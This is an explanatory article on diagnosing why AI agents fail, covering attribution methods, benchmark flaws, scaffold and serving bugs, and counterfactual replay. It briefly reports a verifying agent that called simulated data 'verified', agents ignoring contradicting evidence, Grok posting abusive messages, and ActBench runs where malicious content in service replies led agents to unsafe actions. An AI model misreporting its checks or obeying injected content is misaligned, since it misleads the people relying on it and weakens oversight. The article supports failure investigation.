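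In one software-repair run, the failure began at step 27, when an instruction to write a new parser omitted connecting it to the code that needed it. A judge that looked only for faulty code would have blamed the agent that wrote it. RCTA found the root cause with all four judges in the reported comparison, while none of the five older methods found it with any of them.

The evidence for the comparison stage is thin. On a 200-run subset, RCTA scored 28%. It scored 22% when the researchers replaced the candidate evidence with evenly spaced excerpts, and about 25% when they removed either the instructions or the backward comparison. None of these drops was statistically significant. Only 80 of the 200 runs contained explicit instructions between agents, and in those runs the comparison stage helped only when the root was itself an instruction. An agent that works alone for a week may leave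 no such instructions. An investigator could try the same comparison on a compaction summary, which is in effect an instruction from the agent to its later self.

RCTA did slightly better with stronger judges, reaching 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with the open-weight Kimi K3 on the same subset. Given the whole transcript at once, the same models reached 17.0% and 11.0%, so how the evidence was organised mattered more than which model judged it. A near miss can also help a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway, and on the full benchmark RCTA came within five steps of the root cause in 37% of runs.

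### Why a single pass stops too early

A judge cannot study all of a very long record closely. It opens some of the files, finds something that looks like a mistake and reports it. But a long failed run usually contains several mistakes, and the evidence against the first plausible candidate may be in a part of the log that the judge never opened.

Raj, Lee and colleagues at the data and evaluation company Scale AI propose a remedy called Continual Search in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026). The judge first gives its usual answer. Over three further turns, the researchers tell it to challenge that answer and look for evidence it has not examined. As a control, they start from the same first answer but ask the judge only to reconsider and recheck it. Comparing the two shows whether a gain comes from looking for more evidence or just from being asked again.

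They tested this on MegaRCA-Mix, a set of 50 failed runs whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens. Continual Search raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, compared with 0.479 for the control (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false findings). But GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 under both conditions, so the instruction to look further gave no benefit over the control. These scores aren't comparable with those on LongRCA, because models tested on MegaRCA-Mix have to identify the category of the first consequential error rather than its step number.

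On TRAIL, a benchmark with records of about 100,000 tokens, the judge, Opus 4.8, read 24,000 tokens of distinct evidence with Continual Search and 21,000 in the control. This fits the idea that the judge had been stopping its search too soon. On two benchmarks with short transcripts, the judge had already read most of the evidence before the extra turns, which often led it to abandon a correct answer. Repeated prompting therefore makes sense only when much of the log is still unread.

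Another approach is to give the judge less to read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a small network on successful runs and used it to pick out the 20% of steps that looked least like them. The judge then read only those steps and their immediate neighbours. This raised the step accuracy of six judging methods on Who&When by an average of 7.7 points, and the best reached 50.0%. However, the filter may discard the step where the failure began if that step looks normal, as a note with a wrong date would.

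### A method that needs no step labels

A program can often tell whether a run failed, but finding the decisive step takes an expert. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that learns from runs known to have failed, without an expert marking the step where each one went wrong.

A separate open-weight model reads each step together with the steps before it. For each step, the software averages the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing text, into a single vector v. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the patterns that recur across these vectors mostly reflect ordinary behaviour. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, turns the patterns into a ranked list of directions, and SOAP keeps a band of them, u₁ to u_k. The score of a step is

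S = 1 / (q + ε), where q is the average of (v · u)² over the chosen directions

and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step that matches the ordinary patterns poorly gets a high score.

These scores tend to peak too late. After a wrong click, an agent's failed attempts to recover can look stranger than the click. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. To correct for it, SOAP uses the reading model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier passage as it processes a later one. Each step i then gets some credit for the strangeness of the steps that depend on it:

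new score of i = S(i) + γ × (average score of later steps, weighted by how much each draws on i),

where γ is between 0 and 1.

Using the small model Qwen3.5-9B to read the runs, SOAP identified the exact step where the failure began in 47.6% of the Who&When test runs with automatically assembled teams and 34.5% of those with hand-built teams. The best competing method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. The attention correction added about eight percentage points for the automatically assembled teams but only one for the hand-built teams. The hand-built set has only 29 runs, so 34.5% is ten correct answers.

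SOAP still uses some labelled examples, a fifth of each dataset, to choose γ, the band of directions and other settings. The reading model can also process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, and when a run exceeds that limit, the software drops the oldest steps first. In a run that lasts for days, SOAP therefore could not directly connect a failure to a mistake made much earlier.

### Contrary evidence that the agents did not use

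A transcript often contains the evidence needed to find the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues, whose November 2026 study found that faults usually enter early, also found that in 68 of 95 failed runs (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure appeared. No agent acted on this evidence in 60 of those 68 runs (88%). The agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

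The 88% comes from a study of failed runs, so it isn't the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence overall. An agent that notices the evidence and corrects itself will often succeed, and the study leaves those successes out. Wang, Wen and colleagues also didn't have people check how reliably Claude had annotated the runs.

The finding still helps an investigator who suspects that an agent held a false belief, because the transcript may contain an observation that contradicts it. If that observation reached the agent's context, missing information is not a full explanation. A change of plan is weak evidence that the agent dropped the belief. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

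### What the accuracy scores measure

Step accuracy measures agreement with a label, and people often disagree about the label. Two LongRCA annotators working on the same run chose the same step 40% of the time, and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. Two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the team discarded 60 of the 1,200 runs it had reviewed, so the final labels should be better than one annotator's. But a method that scores 24% is closer to human performance than it looks, because a person wouldn't score 100% either.

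More careful labelling would not remove all of this disagreement. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, point out that a run can have several valid points of repair, and a benchmark with one label per run marks the others wrong. A run may also have more than one root cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, the step they identified as the origin came before the human-labelled step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it.

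A method can also score well without reading the transcript. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step and found it right 67 to 96% of the time. That range comes from three sets of runs in their own collection, in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers, though Canale and Soulis cite it as a result for existing benchmarks in general. The best rule based only on position is right 12% and 16% of the time on the two parts of Who&When, and 5% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks.

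The last-step rule does well on the customer-service runs because most of those agents simply gave up. They stopped or handed the customer to a human, and no earlier action had made success impossible. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Using replay, Naagarajan and Streif could confirm a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. On failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting

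lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that sees only positions.

The original result of 8.8% on Who&When's hand-built teams is lower than the 12% from always naming the last step. That rule works much less well on LongRCA, because half of its failures begin at least 48 steps before the end. It also does poorly when researchers score a diagnosis by rerunning the agent. In ReplayRCA, a strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it was forced to make its correction at the last step.

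Benchmarks with planted errors have a different weakness, because planting an error can leave cues that identify the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, a benchmark that induces mistakes by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. A simple word-based classifier, which scored each step's reasoning without seeing the other steps, found the faulty step in 95% of runs from one agent system and 100% from another. In the second system, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Judges trained on the labels for these planted errors scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, compared with at most nine points for judges without this training.

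Natural failures are harder to spot from wording alone. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The two tied overall, but GPT-4.1 is the better judge for real incidents.

### An example with three candidate steps

Suppose an agent has to order printed programmes for a school concert on Friday 12 June. The transcript includes these steps:

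| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | The agent reads an email that gives the date as Friday 12 June, but writes "Saturday 13 June" in its notes. |
| 6 | It fills in the date on its order sheet from an old version of the school calendar, which also says 13 June. |
| 11 | The printer offers delivery on Thursday, or more cheaply on Saturday morning. The agent chooses Saturday and places the order. |
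| 19 | On Friday evening a teacher asks where the programmes are, and the agent replies that they will arrive in good time. |

The visible error is at step 19, when it is too late to fix. The earliest error is in the note at step 2, but correcting it would not have saved the order, because the agent took the date from the calendar at step 6. Using the notes at step 6 would not have helped either, because they were also wrong. Choosing Thursday delivery at step 11 would have saved the order despite both mistakes. Step 11 is therefore the best step to fix, and the decisive step under the formal definition, although the agent's choice there was sensible because it believed the concert was on Saturday.

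A judge might reasonably give a different answer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), another attribution method, tells its judge to choose an error without which the run could have succeeded, which favours step 11. It also tells the judge to prefer the step that introduced a mistake over later steps that only repeat or spread it, which favours step 2. A benchmark with one label would mark one of these answers wrong, but an investigator would want both. Changing the delivery would have saved this order, but preventing the next failure probably requires replacing the old calendar and making the agent check dates against the original email.

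### The step does not identify the kind of cause

Identifying the step where the failure began doesn't establish its cause. The wrong date at step 2 could be the model's mistake, or the scaffold could have given the model a garbled copy of the email. The choice at step 11 would look the same whether it came entirely from the false date in the context or partly from a disposition to take the cheapest option without checking. A model with that disposition would sometimes choose late delivery even with the right date in its context.

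Some methods also ask the judge for an error type. *RecordRoute* (2026) names the responsible agent, the decisive step and an error type from a fixed list. These types often describe the symptom rather than the cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification" and traced them to five kinds of cause, including invented facts, misread observations and instructions garbled between agents. Each kind of cause needs a different repair.

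*CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, treats the cause as a separate question. Where feasible, the system reruns the failure while varying the model, instructions and tools independently, and it records the cause as unknown if it cannot isolate one. Without these precautions, it might train a sound model to work around a broken tool. For the concert order, the investigator could start with the exact text that the scaffold passed to the model at step 2. If the date was already wrong there, the model did not misread it.

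## Checking the scaffold and the serving system

Comparing the teacher's original email with the text the model received would take minutes and could show that the model wasn't at fault, so checks like this belong early in an investigation. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it repeated itself and lost track of what it was doing. In some sessions the scaffold was deleting the model's earlier reasoning, though anyone reading the transcripts might have blamed the model. Replays and tests of the model usually run through the same software, so an undetected bug can distort those results too.

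### Five checks

An investigator can start by comparing the time of the first failures with the provider's incident log and the release dates of the scaffold, model, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context). Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that on 16 June, between 17:23 and 18:00 UTC, error rates reached about 10% on all Sonnet and Opus models, and that Opus 4.8 stayed near that level until 19:20. An agent that went wrong at 17:40 that day may simply not have received a reply from the model. Incident logs help less with faults that lower quality without causing errors, because the provider may not notice them for weeks. For example, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced on 9 September that a bug had been degrading some answers since 5 August.

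The next check is to compare failure rates across versions, models and routes (the servers and hardware that handle a request). OpenAI did this in October 2025 after complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a feedback tool that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. The team also looked for links between user retention and the software version, operating system, server cluster and hardware. Retention alone would have been weak evidence, because users leave for many reasons, but the team also ran the same tests on every type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, so OpenAI retired them.

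Investigators should also read the actual request that reached the model, because a configuration file shows only what the scaffold was supposed to send. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in a library for building agents, which treated a temperature of 0 as "not set". Developers who chose 0 to get the least random output got the provider's default of nearly 1 instead. Coveo, a search software company, found the same kind of mistake in another library by asking a model for random numbers at temperatures from 0 to 1. At 0, the answers varied about as much as expected at 0.6 or 0.7, but just above 0 they became more predictable.

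The record of each request should include which model answered it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports complaints that Claude Code passes some subtasks to Haiku, a smaller model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. An investigator without those logs could blame the main model for Haiku's mistake. Some discrepancies are harmless, though. OpenAI compared the raw tokens that several months of its software versions had sent to the model and found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, but concluded that they did not affect performance.

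To find the release that introduced a fault, the investigator can rerun the same tasks on older versions while keeping the model and everything else fixed. Version bisection shortens the search by testing the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, discarding the half that cannot contain the change, and repeating. Six tests are enough to find the faulty release among 64 candidates. Reading the code is a poor substitute when nobody knows all of it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

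Each comparison takes many runs because agents behave partly at random. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² runs.

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% requires 200 runs per version. Misjudging a single version makes bisection continue in the wrong half of the releases. Bisection also assumes that one change caused the problem and that no later release undid it.

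If the suspect release changed the system prompt, the investigator can remove its lines one at a time and rerun the tasks. This method, called ablation, also works on the run's history. xAI used it in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had posted abusive messages on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had brought back obsolete instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was therefore a cause, but the model may also have been one, since another model might have followed the same lines without becoming abusive.

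Removing one line at a time can miss the cause when two lines each trigger the failure on their own, so the investigator can also start from a working prompt and add the suspect lines one by one.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, but not developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API. This pointed to the scaffold, because a fault in the weights or the servers should have affected API users too.

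| Change | In effect | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those using the default setting |
| Bug that repeatedly cleared old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those idle for over an hour at some point |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All |

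Together, the changes looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Two of them overlapped for almost two weeks, and none was in effect from 11 to 15 April. A user who never left a session idle would not have encountered the clearing bug. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

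Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence with much less delay, so the decline was an expected tradeoff rather than a bug in the code. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints it restored high effort. Anthropic identified this cause from user feedback and already knew the date and purpose of the change. A user could have tested the explanation by switching back to high effort and repeating some tasks.

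The clearing bug was much harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. A cache saves the system from processing the same history again at every call, but the cached copy expires after a period of inactivity. When a user resumes an old session, the system must therefore process the whole history again. InfoQ reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens. The next message alone would use a significant share of their allowance.

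To reduce this cost, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a session resumed after more than an hour. Instead, every request for the rest of the session made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard all earlier blocks. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, that started a new turn, and the model lost its current reasoning as well. In terms of c = S(h), the procedure S left out the part of the history that explained the agent's choices. The agent kept working without that explanation, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

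Users also reported reaching their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the clearing bug caused this too, because altering the history on every turn prevented the cache from working. A model with poor recall might also waste tokens by repeating its work, but this would not cause cache misses. A jump in cache misses would therefore have been a good clue that the software was at fault.

The faulty change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. It caused the bug only in stale sessions, which a short automated test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal Anthropic experiment on how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public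 version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic doesn't say which observation exposed the bug, but it credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. The bug would have been visible in the requests, because an instruction that belonged in one request appeared in every request after the idle period. Anthropic later asked two models to review the code changes responsible. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that model review could help prevent such bugs, but someone investigating a failure would first have to work out which of many changes to examine.

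Anthropic introduced the instruction to write less on the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing dates could not separate the effects of the new prompt from those of the new model. Because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, Anthropic had told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One test showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new weights could not be the whole explanation. Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

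An effect this small is easy to confuse with chance. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from 67% takes about 3,800 runs with each prompt by the formula above, and anyone who runs enough different tests will eventually see a drop somewhere. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs it used. The drop in a second model makes chance less likely, and removing the line had little downside in any case.

Outside evidence broadly supports Anthropic's account but doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed to the decline. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, which either lower effort or missing reasoning could explain. InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their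 removal. The user wrote a script to counter their effects and reported better output. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five problems at once, so the improvement can't be traced to the length limit specifically. If the user was right about the prompt, that is a good reason to reread the literal request after a reported fix.

### Faults in the serving system

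The Claude Code problems did not affect API users, but faults in the serving system in August and September 2025 affected them as well. Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), describes three overlapping faults.

From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the failures clustered in particular conversations. An investigator should count ten bad replies in one such conversation as roughly one piece of evidence.

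On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic now tests for these out-of-place foreign characters before it deploys new software. OpenAI's Codex team found that some answers switched language mid-sentence because of a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Both faults were in token generation, but the symptom alone was not enough to identify which part had failed.

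At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens triggered an old bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the TPU. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic found these with an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates. For certain model configurations and batch sizes, it sometimes dropped the most likely token. Both c and θ were correct, but the software was no longer drawing properly from p_θ(a | c).

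The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reverted the code. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reverted the code there too as a precaution.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the final result can't detect errors the agent repairs along the way. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations unless users had reported them. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic couldn't readily connect them with that day's traffic change.

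Testing a component directly avoids much of this uncertainty. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations of the whole model. Engineers could, for instance, run the approximate method and an exact one on the same probabilities and compare the results. This would reveal a missing top token without thousands of agent runs, provided that the test used the affected configurations. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method, although it is slightly less efficient.

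### Crashes recorded as agent failures

A scaffold can also make a crash look like an agent's wrong answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues found 26 runs that crashed when a content filter rejected a call in which the coordinating agent was supposed to assess progress. In 25 of them, the scaffold supplied the final answer. All 26 came from Who&When, where they make up 45% of the runs by hand-built teams and none of the 126 runs by automatically assembled ones.

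The benchmark's human annotators blamed the coordinating agent in 4 of those 25 runs and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, in the other 21. A method that learns to pick the web-browsing agent can therefore score well on runs that ended in a provider error. The labels may still be partly right, since an agent could have made a serious mistake before the crash. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded the scaffold fault as secondary to an independent fault in eight of the runs they studied closely. Only a rerun without the filter would show whether the team could still have recovered.

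These crashes are easy to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a plain text search of the raw logs, without a language model. An investigator can also check whether any agent's output contains the final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend that benchmarks mark runs that the scaffold ended and report them separately from agent errors.

### Signs of a scaffold bug

A sudden rise in failures that coincides with a release is a useful sign, but a bug that affects only rare, long sessions may not cause one. Suppose 5% of sessions sit idle for an hour, and a bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 40%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11.5%. Splitting the failure rate by session length and idle time would reveal the problem.

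The date of a sudden rise can also point to the wrong change. Complaints about Sonnet 4 jumped on 29 August, but the routing fault had begun on 5 August. Undoing that day's traffic change would have reduced the failures but left the fault in place. Software can cause a gradual decline too. OpenAI found that a growing share of Codex sessions used compaction, and its tests confirmed that performance fell as compactions in a session increased. The decline may not have come from any single release, because people were using an imperfect feature more often.

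Failures across several models also suggest a scaffold bug, especially if the models come from different developers and are less likely to share a disposition. But the scaffold may still be at fault when only one model fails, because the same bug can affect some models more than others. For example, a model that writes its plans into its visible messages would lose less when the scaffold deletes its reasoning. If an investigator switches to such a model and the failures stop, they may blame the original model even though the bug is still there.

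Recovery after reverting a change is stronger evidence, although the older version may contain a workaround that hides the fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for dropped tokens, and this workaround also happened to mask the compiler bug. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause of the dropped tokens. Restoring the old code would have removed the symptom without fixing the compiler.

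A search through old versions can also miss a bug if the test machines lack the conditions that trigger it. OpenAI tested every version of Codex's command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline in performance. Yet *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, traces a fault to version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025. Each time Codex started, it deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Most users noticed nothing, but on some machines used for scientific computing, programs silently fell back to much slower methods. In one benchmark, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7.

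An agent on such a machine could run out of time and appear slow or incompetent. The settings looked correct in the user's terminal, so johnzfitch printed them from inside a Codex tool call and found them missing. OpenAI's *fix: remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI* explains that the company added the code that deleted them as a general security precaution, not in response to a known problem. OpenAI removed that code in January 2026, more than two months after its investigation had found no single large cause.

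## Replaying the run from a checkpoint

Operators often want to know why one particular run failed. Running the same tasks on two versions of the software can show that a release raised the failure rate, but not why that run failed. To investigate that, an investigator can use counterfactual replay, which means restarting the failed run from a saved state, or checkpoint, with one thing changed, and seeing whether the agent still fails.

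### Why a transcript alone can't establish a cause

Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp of Salesforce argue for replay in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, a workshop paper from November 2026. A judge who reads a finished transcript can see, for example, that the agent skipped a check and that the run then failed. But the transcript doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had made the check. Skipping it may have caused the failure, or skipping checks may be common and usually harmless. Verification failures are also frequent in successful runs, according to the paper that introduced MAST, a list of 14 types of agent failure.

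Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this problem with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, many of which expose the agent to malicious content. They wanted to know which channel delivered the content that led to unsafe actions. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, it arrived in a reply from a service rather than in local files, memory or tool descriptions. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the content that way, so the high share isn't evidence that agents trust such replies too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour involved, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for other channels, but the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so we can't tell from these data whether the channel matters.

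Under the proposed standard, anyone who claims that X in an agent's history caused a failure should restore the run to a working state partway through, continue the same agent with and without X, and compare the results. Few researchers have done this. Two language models coded summaries of 41 papers on agent failures and found at most three in which researchers restored such a state and continued the same agent. The count is rough because the models worked from summaries.

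One objection to replay is that it takes a lot of compute. The ReplayRCA study by Canale and Soulis needed 6,258 continuations and about 66,000 model calls, which read 822 million tokens in total, even though the agents were small models and their failed runs averaged only 66 steps. Replay also takes preparation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built *DoVer*, a system for debugging teams of agents, couldn't use published logs of failed runs because the messages alone don't contain enough information to restart an agent. They had to collect new failures with checkpoints, and adding checkpoints to two existing agent frameworks took considerable engineering.

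A more serious objection is that some environments can't be restored. Nobody can return the customers of Anthropic's shop to their state on 31 March. If only executed interventions counted as evidence, nobody could establish the cause of many real incidents.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp allow for this by accepting an estimator, such as a model that reads transcripts, under two conditions. Its developers must have validated it on a representative set of cases in which interventions established the answer, and they must report its calibration and uncertainty. *AgenTracer* (2025) shows how one might build such an estimator. It labelled more than 2,000 failed runs, partly by replaying them with the agents' actions corrected and partly by planting faults, and then trained a small model to identify the decisive step from the log alone.

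The hard part is making the test cases representative. The runs that researchers can replay are mostly short and simulated, and an estimator that works on those may not work on a three-week deployment with real customers. An investigator who can neither replay a run nor find an estimator validated on similar runs should treat any explanation as a hypothesis. The hypothesis may still be good, and worth acting on if the repair is easy.

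### Restore, change, continue, subtract

ReplayRCA is a benchmark for models that diagnose failures, and Canale and Soulis built it around a simple version of the procedure. The software restores the environment to its state just before step t. It executes a replacement action a′ in place of the agent's original action a, shows the agent the result, and lets the same agent carry on alone. It does this k times, because the agent's behaviour varies. Then comes the placebo, in which the software restores the same state and runs k more continuations from the original action. The score is

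causal repair = (successes after a′) / k − (successes after a) / k.

In one of their cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the diagnosing models, proposed a different email at step 43. With k = 5, the agent succeeded four times after the new email and once after the original, so

causal repair = 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or +60 percentage points.

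Gemini 3.8 Flash chose to change a refund at step 42. The agent failed in all five continuations with that change but succeeded in three of the five placebo continuations from the same step, a difference of −60 percentage points. The placebo at step 42 makes the agent write a new email, whereas the placebo at step 43 keeps the faulty one, and only one of its five continuations succeeded. Five continuations are very few, but this suggests that the faulty email was at least partly due to chance.

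The placebo is necessary because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restored their failed runs at a random step and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a useless change at a random step would have seemed to work more than a quarter of the time.

Agents can also fail at tasks they have already completed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs by teams of agents on web tasks, three times each, with the model's temperature set to 0. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. They also restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, up to three times each, and 6.9% of them succeeded.

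At least one of those successes was spurious. The task was to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, and the original run failed because the agents never obtained the weather records. They didn't obtain them in the rerun either, but they guessed 30% from general historical patterns, which happened to be the accepted answer. An investigator should therefore read some of the successful continuations to check that the original fault is gone.

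Some scoring rules make lucky recoveries look like evidence. The method in *CausalFlow* (2026) tries K replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If the agent would recover by luck with probability r, worthless replacements still make the step look responsible with probability

1 − (1 − r)^K.

For r = 20% and K = 5, this is 67%. Subtracting a placebo rate removes this bias but not the random error from small samples.

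The placebo should also resemble the intervention. If an investigator inserts a note that corrects a date, a good placebo would be a note of the same length about something irrelevant. Replaying the original action isn't a sufficient control, because any interruption might prompt the agent to recheck its work.

### How many continuations are needed

A result of 4/5 successes against 1/5 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the replacement had no effect and five of the ten continuations succeeded anyway, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. Five continuations are enough for ReplayRCA because it averages over many failures, but an investigator with a single incident has nothing to average over.

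Suppose the true success rates are 20% with the placebo and 60% with the change. By the same formula as for comparing two software versions, each group needs about

n = 8 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.2)² = 8 × 0.40 / 0.16 = 20 continuations.

This formula is approximate, and a stricter test designed for small samples needs about 28. Detecting smaller effects requires many more continuations. Separating 20% from 40% takes about 80 in each group, and separating 20% from 30% takes about 300.

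Rare failures are harder still. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n reruns is 1 − 0.99^n. For this to reach 95%,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the investigator needs 299 reruns.

Even 100 successful reruns in a row are weak evidence that the failure is gone, because an agent that fails in 1% of runs would succeed 100 times in a row 37% of the time. Showing that a repair has halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would take nearly 5,000 runs with the repair and as many without it.

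A well-placed checkpoint can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If an agent copies a date wrongly in 2% of runs, and half of those runs fail as a result, the error causes failure in 1% of runs from the start but in 50% of runs continued from a checkpoint just after it. A few dozen continuations would be enough to test whether correcting the date prevents the failure. Finding out why the agent copied the date wrongly would require a checkpoint before the error and many more continuations.

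Stopping each continuation early also helps. If the question is whether the agent deletes a folder, the investigator doesn't need to wait for it to finish the week's work. However, this only works when the investigator can define the failure as a particular event, and it can miss a deletion that happens after the cut-off.

If only a limited number of continuations can be run, someone who wants to explain a single run should use them on that run, while someone who wants to know why an agent fails in general should spread them across more runs. When Canale and Soulis used one continuation per intervention instead of five, a diagnosing model's overall score changed by only 3.2 points on average. They estimate that telling apart two models whose scores differ by 10 points would take about 84 failures.

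### What ReplayRCA found

The agents in ReplayRCA work in a simulated back office for an online retailer, with customers, orders, refunds and stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy filed beside the current one, or a blandly titled memo that changes the promised delivery dates because of a strike. A program scores the final state by comparing it with the correct one, down to the cent, so no judge is needed.

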